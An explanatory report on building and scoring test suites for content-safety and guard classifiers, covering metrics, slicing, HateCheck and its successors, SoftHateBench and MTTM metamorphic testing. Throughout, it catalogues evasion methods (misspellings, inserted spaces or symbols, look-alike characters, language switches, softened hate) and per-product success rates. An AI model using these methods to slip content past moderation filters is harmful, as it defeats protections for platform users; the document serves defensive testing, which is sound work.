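# Slice-based and adversarially perturbed test suites for content-safety classifiers

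## What the classifiers decide and how a test suite scores them

A content-safety classifier is a model that scores text for violations of a content policy, such as a ban on threats or insults. Social platforms run these classifiers on posts and comments, and chatbot companies run them on users' messages and the chatbot's replies. People trying to get banned text past a classifier often misspell the offending word, put spaces inside it or switch to another script. Developers therefore keep test suites of deliberately altered texts, rerun them when the classifier changes, and report results separately for different kinds of text. How reliably a good result predicts good performance on real abuse depends on what the suite contains and what its score measures.

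### From a policy to a decision

A forum might forbid its members to insult each other. If someone posts "You are an idiot," the classifier gives the comment a score, say 0.92. To turn scores into decisions, the operator has to choose a classification threshold, and only texts that score above it count as violations. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* explains this with the example of a spam filter. With the same model, the forum would flag this comment at a threshold of 0.5 but leave it up at 0.95.

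Deciding what to do with flagged content is a separate step from classifying it. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a post is, for instance, hate speech, and a different system that decides whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to human reviewers. Developers can also use another company's classifier for the scoring and build the rest themselves. OpenAI's *Moderation* documentation describes a service that accepts text or images and returns an overall flag, plus a yes or no and a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy and not as an automatic block. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* introduces a similar service, which scores comments for attributes such as toxicity, insult and threat so that moderators can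 sort them or readers can filter them. Perspective API stays in operation until December 31, 2026.

A guard model is a content-safety classifier that screens the inputs or outputs of a language model. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) separates input moderation, which looks for harmful requests, from output moderation, which looks for harmful responses. If a user asks a chatbot to write a note calling a colleague an idiot, input moderation checks the request and output moderation checks the finished note. Guard models and platform classifiers are not always distinct. *Watching the AI Watchdogs* (Achara and Chhabra, 2025) examines classifiers that moderate social media and also keep unsafe text out of the data developers use to fine-tune language models.

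Developers can apply a written policy to a classifier in two ways. For a traditional classifier, they collect thousands of examples, label them according to the policy and train on the labels. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out, such a classifier is not given the policy. It infers the rule from the examples, so changing the rule means retraining. gpt-oss-safeguard, the guard model released with that announcement, takes the policy as input along with each piece of content it classifies. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends a policy in four parts: instructions, definitions of terms, criteria for what violates and what is safe, and short examples from both sides of the boundary. The forum's policy might list "You are an idiot" as a 1 (violates) and "I am an idiot, I left my keys at work" as a 0 (safe).

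The policy also determines the right answer to every test case. Under the category definitions in OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), hateful content about a religion is "hate", while hateful content about chess players is "harassment", because chess players are not a protected group. A suite built for a policy without that distinction would mark some correct answers as wrong. If the forum later bans the word "idiot" outright, the same comment about the keys becomes a violation.

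Some systems use more than one threshold. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a guard for prompts in Bangla, computes the probability that a prompt is unsafe and an uncertainty score, which is 1 minus the probability of the most likely class. The guard refuses the prompt if the unsafe probability is at least 0.43. Otherwise, it sends the prompt to review if the uncertainty is at least 0.45, and allows it if not. For example, a prompt with a probability of 0.38 for unsafe and 0.50 for its most likely class has an uncertainty of 0.50, so it goes to review. A second profile, meant to catch more, lowers the refusal threshold to 0.35, so the guard refuses the same prompt.

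Guard models that write their verdict as text need another way to adjust strictness. In *OpenGuardrails* (2025), the first word of the verdict is "safe" or "unsafe", and the platform compares the model's probability for that word with an adjustable threshold. The guard models in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) can also label a text "controversial", which strict mode counts as unsafe and loose mode counts as safe. The report's average scores use whichever mode did better on each benchmark. A deployer who must choose one mode in advance can at best match that average, so it matters which setting produced a published score.

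No confidence threshold eliminates the tradeoff between missing harmful content and removing innocent posts. Techdirt's *The Good, The Bad, And The Stupid* quotes an announcement in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, says that if Meta requires higher confidence before taking content down, it will catch less bad material but also accidentally remove fewer innocent people's posts.

### Counting right and wrong decisions

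Suppose the forum's developers test the classifier on 500 comments with known labels, at one fixed threshold.

| | Flagged | Allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Insults | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless comments | 30 | 370 | 400 |
| Total | 120 | 380 | 500 |

Suppose a test suite has 100 harmful cases and 400 harmless ones, and a classifier flags 90 of the harmful cases and 30 of the harmless ones. Recall, or the detection rate, is the share of harmful cases that the classifier flags (90 of 100, or 90%). The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags (30 of 400, or 7.5%). Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful (90 of 120, or 75%). Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right (90 plus 370 out of 500, or 92%). Many papers also give an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is about 82% in this example.

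Accuracy is the easiest of these to misread. A classifier that allowed everything would score 80% on this table while catching no insults. Google's definitions of the metrics give a more extreme case, in which only 1% of examples are positive and a model that always predicts "negative" is 99% accurate but useless.

Recall and the false positive rate each use a single row of the table, so adding more harmless comments of the same kind would change neither. Precision uses both rows, so it also depends on prevalence, the share of harmful texts in the traffic a classifier receives. One comment in five is an insult in this table, and on a forum with a smaller share of insults, the same classifier's precision would be below 75%.

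All of these figures depend on the classifier's threshold. Raising the threshold tends to reduce false positives but let more harmful texts through. This complicates comparisons between versions, because a score of 0.7 from a new model may not mean the same as 0.7 from the old one. OpenAI warns users that it plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service and that policies based on its scores may need recalibration. It is fairer to compare the versions' recall at the same false positive rate.

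### What goes into a suite

A suite of altered texts starts from seed cases, which are unaltered texts with checked labels. For example, the forum's developers have labeled "You are an idiot" as an insult. They alter harmful seed cases to make evasion variants, which keep the original meaning and label, such as "You are an id1ot" and "You are an i d i o t". All variants made by the same kind of alteration form a variant family. The first example belongs to the character-swap family and the second to the added-space family.

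Altering a text can make its original label wrong. If enough letters are swapped, no reader recognises the insult, and a classifier is right to allow the text. *Alteron* (2026), a tool for comparing versions of text classifiers, runs automated checks on each altered text, keeps only the pairs that pass, and logs the rejected ones for later inspection.

A classifier that flags every comment would get a perfect score on a suite made only of insults. Suites therefore also need contrast cases, which are harmless texts that closely resemble harmful ones and that the classifier should allow. "I am an idiot, I left my keys at work" contains the same word as the seed case but insults only the speaker. Meta illustrates the difficulty with three images. The first, a seed case in this report's terms, carries a false headline about public health. The second, an evasion variant, is a screenshot of the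 first with a computer's menu bar along the top, so the headline is still false. The third, a contrast case, looks almost identical, but two small word changes have made the headline true. A system has to treat the second image like the first and the third differently.

Developers can also produce contrasts in bulk. To make training data, OpenAI filled the blank in sentences such as "[subject] is selfish" with a demographic group to get hateful examples, and with an object such as a black blanket to get safe ones. The same method would work for test cases. The chatbot's own refusals are a natural source of contrasts for guard models, since OpenAI cautions that a refusal can trigger a flag merely by discussing the harmful subject. Altering harmless texts as well as harmful ones, as Waibl and colleagues do, also helps. If the forum's classifier flags "You are an ang3l", it has probably learned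 to treat digits inside words as a sign of harm.

A slice is a subset of test cases that share a stated property, such as harm type, language, target group or kind of alteration. Slices can overlap. For example, "You are an id1ot" belongs to the slices for insults, English texts and character swaps. In *Slice-based Learning* (2019), practitioners write short functions that pick out the subsets critical to their application. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) instead describes a search for subsets on which a model does badly. These subsets should be easy to understand, large enough to matter and unlikely to have produced bad results by chance. One more miss among ten harmful cases lowers recall by ten points, so a slice's score needs a confidence interval, especially when the slice is small.

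### Why one total misleads

A suite of 1,000 cases might contain 900 plain texts and 100 evasion variants. A classifier that gets 97% of the plain texts and 30% of the variants right makes 873 + 30 = 903 correct decisions. Its overall accuracy is 90.3%, even though evasions such as swapping a letter get past it 70% of the time.

The total barely registers the altered cases because they are a tenth of the suite. If the classifier lost its remaining ability on them altogether, overall accuracy would fall by just three points, to 87.3%. Worse, a small gain on the large slice can hide a large loss on the small one:

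| Slice | Cases | Old version, correct | New version, correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain | 900 | 873 (97%) | 891 (99%) |
| Altered | 100 | 30 (30%) | 12 (12%) |
| All | 1,000 | 903 (90.3%) | 903 (90.3%) |

The new version catches fewer than half as many of the altered texts as the old one did, but the total is unchanged. Splitting the score by slice shows this loss. Splitting the altered cases again by variant family could show, for instance, that the new version still handles added spaces and does worse only on character swaps.

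### Three questions behind one score

A reader of a figure like 90.3% may want to know whether a known weakness has returned, whether the new version is better than the old one, or how much real abuse the classifier catches. Answering each one requires different test cases and often different arithmetic.

A regression suite is a stored set of test cases that developers rerun on every new classifier version to detect lost abilities and the return of known weaknesses. Suppose an early version of the forum's classifier let "You are an id1ot" through, and the developers fixed the problem and added the comment to the suite. If version 4 flags the comment and version 5 allows it, the weakness has returned, regardless of the total score. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a compact frozen suite, built from core uses and earlier failures, that runs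 automatically whenever the model or its prompt templates change. *Alteron* stores its test set with a hash, a digital fingerprint that reveals any later edit, so that every version is tested on the same cases. Because developers fill a regression suite with failures they already know about, a score near 100% shows that old repairs still hold but doesn't estimate how the classifier will perform on new text.

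To find out whether the new version is better, developers need test cases that they did not use to repair either version. If a classifier was trained on "id1ot" after missing it, getting "id1ot" right is only weak evidence that it will catch misspellings it was not trained on. Developers also have to decide what "better" means. The new version in the table got 18 more plain cases right and 18 more altered cases wrong, and whether that is progress depends on how much each kind of mistake harms the forum. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares a new system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, deploys the system only once it consistently beats current methods, and keeps watching for unexpected changes afterwards. This is a sensible rule, but the account does not specify which cases go into the comparison or how much weight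 each one gets.

How much real abuse the classifier catches is the hardest of the three, because the answer depends on texts that may be in nobody's suite. The developers chose to make a tenth of their cases altered; abusers are under no obligation to keep to that share. Suppose the classifier's recall is 97% on plain abuse and 30% on altered abuse. If a share *w* of real abuse is altered, overall recall is

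$$0.97(1-w) + 0.30w.$$

This gives 90.3% when *w* is 10% and 63.5% when *w* is 50%. The suite cannot provide *w* or recall for kinds of abuse it leaves out. The latter is a problem of coverage, which is the share of real abuse, by kind or by volume, that a suite represents.

Figures from live platforms can have a similar gap. Meta's *How technology detects violations* (2023) reports that, for most types of violation, its technology finds more than 90% of the content it acts on before anyone reports it. The denominator is only the content that Meta acted on. Suppose members of the forum post 1,000 insults in a month, the forum removes 100 of them, and its classifier found 92 of those before any member complained. The forum could truthfully announce a rate of 92% with 900 insults still on the site. To estimate what share of all the insults the classifier catches, the forum would have to sample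 comments regardless of the scores the classifier gave them and have people label each one.

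## HateCheck: a suite divided by type of expression

HateCheck is a public test suite for classifiers that detect hate speech in English. Most earlier evaluations trained a classifier on part of a labeled dataset and scored it on the held-out rest, which tends to have the same gaps as the training part. If almost every slur in the dataset appears in a hateful post, a classifier that flags all slurs will do well on the held-out part too. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *HATECHECK*, instead wrote short test texts and sorted them into 29 slices, each containing one way of expressing hate or one kind of harmless text that resembles it.

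HateCheck defines hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at people because they belong to one. Characteristics such as race, religion, disability, sex and sexual orientation define a protected group. Under this definition "You are an idiot" is not hate speech, and HateCheck includes a slice of such personal insults that a classifier should allow.

### Choosing the slices

The team started with 59 candidate slices. Some came from published taxonomies of abuse and from studies of classifiers' errors, which had found, for instance, that classifiers have trouble with negated phrases such as "I don't hate trans people". Others came from interviews with 21 employees of 16 British, German and American NGOs, most of which monitor and report online hate. Several interviewees worried that users who quote a hateful post to condemn it get flagged themselves. In response, the team created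 two slices of counter speech, one for replies that quote the hateful text and one for replies that only refer to it.

Two rules cut the 59 candidates to 29. The first limited the suite to single English texts, which ruled out images, other languages and anything that depends on a conversation. For example, "Yes, all of them" can be a hateful reply to one post and a harmless reply to another. The second required a label that people broadly agree on. This excluded humor, because whether people judge a joke about a group to be hateful depends heavily on their values.

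Both rules make the scores easier to interpret, since a wrong answer is clearly a classifier error. They also make the suite easier than real moderation, because the text alone always determines the correct label. People can try to evade a classifier by phrasing hate as a joke or putting it in a reply, and HateCheck has no slice for either.

Of the 29 slices, 18 contain hateful text and 11 contain contrast cases. The hateful slices include derogatory statements, threats, slurs, profanity, negation, hate phrased as a question or an opinion, and altered spelling. HateCheck keeps overlap between slices small, for example by separating slurs from profanity, so that a low score has one likely cause. As a result, it can't show how a classifier handles text that contains both slurs and profanity.

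### Writing and checking the cases

Röttger and colleagues generated most of HateCheck's cases from templates such as "I hate [IDENTITY]", filling the gap with the names of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Other templates had a gap for a slur. The 460 templates yielded 3,495 cases, and the team wrote another 406 individually, including a harmless curse about forgotten keys.

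Ten trained annotators then labeled the 3,901 texts, five to each text. For 3,879 of them, at least four of the five agreed with the intended label. The team removed the other 22, along with every case made from the same templates to keep the number of cases equal across groups. In total, they removed 173 cases, leaving 3,728, of which 2,563 are hateful and 1,165 are not.

Templates make comparisons between groups fair, but they also make slices look larger than they are. A slice of 140 cases typically consists of 20 sentences, each repeated for seven groups. If a classifier catches 74% of such a slice, the 95% margin of error would be about ±7 percentage points if all 140 cases were independent. But if the classifier gives the same verdict whichever group a sentence names, the slice effectively has only 20 cases, and the margin is about ±19 points.

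### How contrast cases expose keyword rules

Each contrast case differs as little as possible from a hateful one. For example, "I love immigrants" is the counterpart of "I hate immigrants". A classifier that flags any sentence containing the word "immigrants" will correctly flag the hateful sentence but will also flag the friendly one.

Röttger and colleagues tested four classifiers with the suite. Two were versions of BERT, a language model that researchers often adapted for classification, each trained on a different public set of labeled tweets. The other two were commercial. They tested Perspective in December 2020, using its "identity attack" score with a threshold of 0.5, and SiftNinja, from the company Two Hat, in January 2021. The results are now dated, but they show well what contrast cases are for.

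Perspective got 76.6% of all cases right, the highest total of the four classifiers. It caught 89.5% of the hateful cases but wrongly flagged 51.8% of the harmless ones. Because 69% of the suite is hateful, a classifier that flagged everything would score 69%, about 8 points below Perspective and higher than either version of BERT (63.2% and 60.2%).

The table gives the percentage of correct decisions on three kinds of hateful text and their harmless counterparts. The BERT column shows results for the version with the better overall score.

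| Slice | Correct decision | BERT | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Slurs used hatefully | Flag | 60.4 | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Slurs reclaimed by the group itself | Allow | 39.5 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| Hate with profanity | Flag | 82.9 | 100.0 | 1.4 |
| Profanity without hate | Allow | 99.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Hate that negates a positive statement | Flag | 85.0 | 96.4 | 2.9 |
| Negated hate | Allow | 12.8 | 3.8 | 96.2 |

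Perspective allowed 5 of 133 sentences (3.8%) that negate hate, such as "No Muslim deserves to die". It did little better on counter speech, allowing 15.6% of the replies that quote hate and 18.4% of those that refer to it. Some of its high recall evidently came from reacting to hateful phrases regardless of how they were used. It handled profanity better, flagging every hateful text with a swear word and allowing nearly every harmless one, so it was not relying on swear words alone.

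SiftNinja classified 96.2% of the negated hate cases correctly, but it did so by allowing almost everything, since it caught only 9.0% of all the hateful cases. A high score on a contrast slice therefore means little without the score on its hateful counterpart.

The average for a slice can also hide differences within it. The BERT version in the table got 39.5% of the reclaimed slurs right, including all 15 cases with one word, 17 of 19 with another, and none of the 47 with the remaining three. When the template cases are sorted by target group, the same model classified 34.9% of the cases about women correctly, compared with between 69% and 74% for each of the other six groups. Perspective's accuracy was close to 80% for all seven.

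### Five kinds of altered spelling

Five of the hateful slices are variant families. HateCheck uses variants written by hand, whereas the later suite MTTM generates its variants with a program.

| Alteration | Example | Cases | BERT, % caught | Perspective, % caught |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Swapped neighboring letters | "haet" | 133 | 69.9 | 88.7 |
| Missing letters | "cancr" | 140 | 59.3 | 74.3 |
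| Missing spaces between words | "Deathto" | 141 | 68.1 | 80.1 |
| Added spaces inside words | "k i l l" | 173 | 43.9 | 74.0 |
| Digits or symbols for letters | "sh1t" | 173 | 48.0 | 68.2 |

Perspective's combined recall on these altered-spelling slices is about 76%, compared with about 95% on the other hateful cases. The hardest type of alteration also varies by model. Added spaces were hardest for BERT, perhaps because it processes text as words and word fragments, and the spaces split a word into single letters. Digits and symbols were hardest for Perspective.

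However, the spelling slices lack contrast cases because every altered text in HateCheck is hateful. Developers who reuse these five families should add harmless altered texts such as "You are an ang3l".

### Scores of current models

Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, ran four language models on HateCheck in September 2026. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on hateful cases and the accuracy on harmless ones. By that measure Perspective scored 68.9% in 2020. All four of the new models score above 95%, and their 95% confidence intervals overlap:

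| Model | Balanced accuracy | Hateful templates with different verdicts for different groups |
|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek Flash | 96.6% (96.0–97.3) | 6.2% (3.7–8.9) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 96.5% (95.8–97.2) | 2.2% (0.6–3.7) |
| Hy4 Preview | 95.9% (95.2–96.6) | 10.5% (7.4–13.8) |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 95.3% (94.5–96.1) | 0.9% (0.0–2.2) |

These models now have nearly the same total score, but they still differ when results are split by target group, and the ranking changes. MiniMax has the lowest total score but is the most consistent across groups. Hy4 classifies about one in ten hateful templates differently when only the name of the group changes.

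To find out which groups lose from this, Wang and Song used the 421 templates that exist in identical form for all seven groups. For a group *g*, they computed

$$\Delta_g = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\left(e_{tg} - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{h \neq g} e_{th}\right),$$

where *T* is the set of hateful templates and *e* is 1 if the model misses that template's sentence about that group and 0 if it catches it. A sentence that the model misses only when it concerns women adds 1 to the sum for women. If the model also misses the versions about three other groups, the sentence adds 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. The average for women was 8.3 percentage points for Hy4, 4.4 for DeepSeek and 1.6 for GLM.

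The models also had to explain their verdicts. In 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed the sentence about women, it called the hostility personal or denied that it targeted a group, but cited protected status when the same sentence was about another group. Adding HateCheck's definition to the prompt, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, did not eliminate the gap. Such explanations may not reflect how a model reached its verdict, and Wang and Song treat them only as its stated criteria.

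They also found that all four models fail on the same cases 9.5 times as often as independent errors would predict. Many of these shared failures are insults to individuals, which HateCheck labels non-hateful and the models classify as hateful, so they reflect a difference in policy. The last few points on HateCheck therefore partly measure how closely a model matches HateCheck's definition of hate, and a developer with a broader policy should not try to gain them.

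Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026), in *SoftHateBench*, also found that the top models had similar accuracy, with GPT5-mini at 95.1%, DeepSeek-V3.1 at 94.6% and GPT-OSS at 92.8%. HateCheck still distinguishes some older open models. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), the average error on texts with added spaces was 8% for Llama-3, 33% for Mistral and 25% for Flan-T5. All three did worst on counter speech that quotes hate, with errors of 94%, 77% and 85%, so the weakness that Perspective had in 2020 was still common in models tested five years later.

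### What a pass means

Röttger and colleagues say that a good score on a slice shows only the absence of a particular weakness. They call this "negative predictive power". A failure is informative because it consists of clear mistakes on simple sentences. If a classifier allows "k i l l", for example, it has a problem with added spaces. But a classifier that catches all 173 cases in that slice could still miss a text that combines added spaces with digits, or a spaced-out word that isn't in the suite. They therefore recommend HateCheck as a supplement to testing on real held-out posts.

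Passing HateCheck also becomes weaker evidence over time, because the suite stays the same while language changes. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) ranked 20 models on HateCheck and on two tests of changing language. The first test scored the models separately on Reddit posts from each year from 2017 to 2022 and averaged the results. The second used 341 sentences, each with one word replaced by a recent coinage of the same meaning. HateCheck's rank correlation was −0.27 with the Reddit test and −0.07 with the new-word test, on a scale where 1 means that two tests rank the models in the same order and −1 means that the order is reversed.

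Based on this study, a developer choosing between models has no good reason to expect the one with the higher HateCheck rank to handle new language better. The evidence is too weak to conclude that doing well on HateCheck makes a model worse at newer language. The 90% confidence intervals run from −0.59 to 0.13 and from −0.44 to 0.32, so both include zero, and three of the 20 models gave every text in the new-word test the same label.

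### Other languages

Three later suites cover areas that HateCheck left out, some of them because of its selection rules. *MULTILINGUAL HATECHECK* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to Arabic, Dutch, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Mandarin, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish. It has 36,582 cases, almost ten times as many as the original. Native speakers adapted the sentences and chose seven protected groups for each language, such as lower-caste people for Hindi.

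The team dropped the slices for reclaimed slurs and for harmless words that look like slurs, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents. It also replaced most or all of the spelling slices for Arabic and Mandarin. Arabic writers may use Arabizi, a chat alphabet of Latin letters and digits, and Mandarin writers can swap a character for one that sounds the same or write the word in Latin letters. Translating HateCheck's five English spelling slices would have missed all of these variations.

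The team trained a multilingual model on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese posts and scored it with macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless texts. The model scored 84.7 on held-out Spanish posts but only 69.5 on the Spanish part of the suite. It did worst on Hindi (58.1) and Arabic (59.4), which were not in its hate speech training data. Its accuracy on negated hate ranged from 10.0% in Hindi to 43.6% in Mandarin, so the problem with negation was not limited to English. In Arabic, it caught 85.6% of hateful texts with accepted alternative spellings but 60.9% of those in Arabizi.

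The annotators disagreed more than those for the English suite. The language experts attributed most of the disagreement to annotators not following the guidelines, so the team kept every case and published the individual labels. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) added Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, and used a stricter rule. It kept a case only if all three annotators agreed with the intended label and nobody objected to its quality, which left 13,579 of the 16,415 cases checked. Slang was the hardest category for the models.

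### Rules from a real platform

HateCheck sorts hate mainly by how people express it, while *HateModerate* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) sorts it by which of the 41 guidelines in Facebook's November 2022 hate speech policy it breaks. Graduate students searched existing datasets for texts that matched each guideline. They found hardly any for some guidelines, including three for the ban on offering to change people's sexual orientation or gender identity. The team filled such gaps with handwritten texts and texts from GPT-3.

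For contrast cases, the team ranked the harmless texts in DynaHate, a large hate speech corpus, by their similarity to the hateful examples for each rule. It kept the closest 100, and annotators removed those unrelated to the rule. The finished dataset has 7,704 examples, 4,796 of them hateful.

OpenAI's moderation service failed on 1.1% of HateCheck and 36.5% of the HateModerate test set. A classifier can therefore get near-perfect results on HateCheck and still fail often elsewhere, though coverage may not explain the whole difference. OpenAI did not build the service to enforce Facebook's policy, and annotators agreed only moderately on which hateful texts matched which rule (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement). Zheng and colleagues also excluded from their test set any data that the tested models might have trained on, but this does not rule out that the models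 trained on HateCheck.

The results for each rule are more useful to a developer than the total. Facebook ranked its rules in four tiers by severity. On average, four classifiers missed 34% of the hateful examples in each of the two most severe tiers, 59% in the third and 52% in the fourth. Most of them missed a post calling for women to become property again. HateCheck's slices would not have revealed these differences, because none of them follows Facebook's tiers.

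A suite built this way covers one platform's rules at one date. If the rules change, someone has to find and check new examples.

### Hostility without explicit abuse

HateCheck has a slice for implicit derogation, but the hostility of sentences such as "I'd rather die than date [IDENTITY]" is still plain. The hostility in SoftHateBench is much less explicit. To build it, Su and colleagues took hateful posts from six public datasets and used a language model to extract each post's conclusion, for example that a group deserves to be expelled. They then worked backwards to a widely shared belief and a claim about the group, two milder statements that lead a reader towards that conclusion. The text includes both statements but omits the conclusion. In one example, the first statement is that public institutions often ban clothing that promotes a religious ideology, and the second is that several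 secular states have rejected Muslim women's headscarves.

The benchmark has 4,745 such texts about 28 target groups, plus two vaguer versions of each. One replaces the group's name with a hint, and the other turns the argument into a social media post with disclaimers such as "I'm not against anyone's personal beliefs". Including the 4,745 original hateful posts, the total is 18,980 texts. Average recall over 12 models fell from 76.8% on the original posts to 43.5% on the basic soft versions, 32.9% on those with a hinted group and 21.2% on those with disclaimers.

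How the dataset was built accounts for part of this drop. Su and colleagues kept an original post only if more than 7 of 11 detectors flagged it, and several of those detectors were among the models they later tested. They also discarded soft texts that two other hate speech classifiers flagged. These filters favored original posts that were easy to detect and soft texts that were hard to detect. The 18,980 texts also include no harmless cases.

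A smaller comparison with harmless counterparts avoids that last problem. GPT5-mini got 72.6% of those cases right, DeepSeek-V3.1 62.3% and GPT-OSS 55.1%. The gap between the highest and lowest scores is 17.5 points, compared with 2.3 points for the same models on HateCheck. People, too, found the task harder than HateCheck. In a balanced sample of 500 texts, the majority vote of three annotators matched the intended label in 85.7% of cases.

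Allowing a SoftHateBench text may not always be a mistake. The annotators recognized a hostile position in 85% of the basic soft texts they checked but in only 64% of those with disclaimers. The headscarf example comes from a post whose author wanted to set fire to a woman's headscarf. The soft version contains no threat, so it fails to keep the seed case's meaning, which an evasion variant should do. Su and colleagues call such texts "policy-compliant". A forum that bans only open attacks on a group would be right to allow the headscarf text, but one that bans even polite arguments for excluding people might want its classifier to flag it.

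## MTTM: generating evasion variants from known harmful text

The HateCheck team wrote its misspelled cases by hand, which limits how many a suite can hold. A program can produce far more, but someone has to label them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) avoided most of that labeling in *MTTM* by using metamorphic testing, a method from software engineering.

### Testing without new labels

Metamorphic testing compares two outputs of the same program, so it can be used when nobody knows the right answer that an ordinary test would check against. For example, a tester who doesn't know the sine of 1.3 can still check that a calculator gives the same sine for 1.3 and π − 1.3. The rule that links the two outputs is called a metamorphic relation.

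For a classifier *f*, a text *x* and an alteration *T* that preserves meaning, the relation is

$$f(T(x)) = f(x).$$

Suppose a program changes "You are an idiot" to "You are an id1ot", and the forum's classifier flags the original but allows the variant. The two decisions can't both be right. Since the seed case has a checked label, the error must be in the decision on the variant, and nobody has to label the variant to find the error.

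The relation requires only consistency, so a classifier that allows every text satisfies it. MTTM avoids this problem by starting only from harmful texts that the product under test already flags.

### Where the alteration rules came from

To find out how people alter text, Wang and colleagues sampled 2,000 sentences from four public datasets: English tweets, English text-message spam, Chinese comments from the shopping site Taobao, and abusive Chinese sentences. Three annotators decided whether each sentence was toxic and whether its writer had altered it on purpose to get past moderation. By majority vote, they judged 1,476 sentences toxic and 121 of those deliberately altered. The team sorted the alterations into eleven methods and wrote a rule for each.

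| Rule | Example | Share of the 121 sentences |
|---|---|---:|
| Word that sounds alike | "Nite" for "Night" | 36.4% |
| Abbreviation | "ASAP" | 15.7% |
| Switch of language | "Hola" for "Hello" | 14.9% |
| Extra characters | "H\*ell\*o" | 13.2% |
| Look-alike character | "1" for "l" | 12.3% |
| Masked character | "H\*llo" | 7.4% |
| Space inside a word | "Hell o" | 6.6% |
| Character split in two | "VV" for "W" | 5.0% |
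| Swapped characters | "Waether" | 4.1% |
| Harmless text around the harmful text | Sports news around an advertisement | 2.5% |
| Two characters merged | "Eam" for "Earn" | 0.8% |

The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some sentences contain several alterations. The sample also supports some rules better than others. Sound-alike words appeared in 44 sentences, surrounding text in three and merged characters in one. The annotators also had to guess at intent, since someone who types "Nite" may just be writing casually.

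### Generating and checking the variants

MTTM selects which words to alter, because changing a word like "the" is unlikely to affect a classifier's verdict. For each dataset, it picks the 20 words most typical of toxic text compared with general writing. It then applies a rule to each of those words that appears in a seed case. The language rule, for instance, translates English words into Spanish and Chinese words into English. The surrounding-text rule instead leaves the words unchanged and adds a harmless sentence before or after the seed.

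The error rate depends on the generator's settings as well as the product being tested. Wang and colleagues found more errors when they altered more words, up to a list of about 40, and fewer when they altered only half of the listed words in each sentence. A developer who makes the generator more aggressive can therefore expect a higher error rate from an unchanged classifier.

To check the output, the team generated 100 variants with each method, 1,100 in total. Two annotators rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that a text was toxic and that real users might alter text that way. The averages were 4.51 for toxicity and 4.12 for realism. When judging toxicity, the annotators saw seeds and variants one at a time in shuffled order, so they couldn't use the seed to decipher its variant. But an average over all the methods can hide one that often makes text unreadable. The realism rating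 is also weaker evidence than a comparison with variants that people wrote, such as those in the ANTHRO and NoisyHate collections.

### What the error finding rate counts

MTTM's main result is the error finding rate:

$$\text{EFR} = \frac{\text{variants that the product allows}}{\text{variants generated from seeds that it flagged}}.$$

The denominator of the error finding rate leaves out every harmful text that the product missed in its original form. Huawei's software flagged only 598 of 1,515 abusive sentences and missed the other 61%. Suppose it also missed all variants of those, along with 46% of the variants of the 598 it flagged. It would then catch variants of about 321 sentences, or 21% of the original 1,515. An error finding rate of 46% makes the software look much better than a recall of 21% would. Each product also has its own seeds, so the rates for two products are measured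 on different texts.

Wang and colleagues reported rates of up to 83.9% for Google's Perspective, 51% for Baidu's software (52.2% in their detailed results) and 82.5% for Huawei's. Each is the highest rate for any single rule on any kind of content. The figures describe the products as they were in or before 2023. The table below compares the highest rates with the lowest and with a simple average over the eleven sets of variants in the detailed results. Those results split extra characters into letters and symbols, and omit merged characters because every product passed that rule.

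| Product and content | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Google, abuse | 19.4% | 56.4% | 83.9% |
| Google, pornography | 8.3% | 27.0% | 51.6% |
| Baidu, abuse | 0.0% | 18.1% | 38.0% |
| Baidu, spam | 0.0% | 35.4% | 52.2% |
| Baidu, pornography | 0.0% | 26.1% | 42.4% |
| Huawei, abuse | 0.0% | 46.3% | 77.4% |
| Huawei, spam | 0.0% | 49.4% | 82.5% |
| Huawei, pornography | 0.0% | 33.4% | 49.3% |

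Adding rules can raise the maximum even if the product stays the same, and can never lower it. The maximum is relevant to the threat from a persistent evader who tries everything and keeps what works. The average isn't a typical rate either, because it weights every rule equally, and people use some alterations more often than others.

The separate rates are more useful for deciding what to fix. On the two Chinese products, inserting symbols into words worked between 0% and 2.2% of the time, while inserting letters worked between 12.1% and 63.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues suspect that the companies strip unusual symbols before classifying a text, a step that a Baidu patent describes. If a developer put both kinds of insertion in one variant family, the average rate would hide that the remaining problem is mostly letter insertion.

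### The audio version

*Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same method to speech. Its tool, MTAM, has fourteen rules, which include changing the speed, adding echo or background noise, and substituting sound-alike words. The team tested five commercial products. They started with 100 harmful clips per kind of content and, for each product, kept only the clips it flagged.

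| Product | Language tested | Average error finding rate |
|---|---|---:|
| Tencent | Chinese | 51.1% |
| Gladia | English | 38.6% |
| Baidu | Chinese | 35.1% |
| AssemblyAI | English | 18.3% |
| Nextdata | Chinese | 16.7% |

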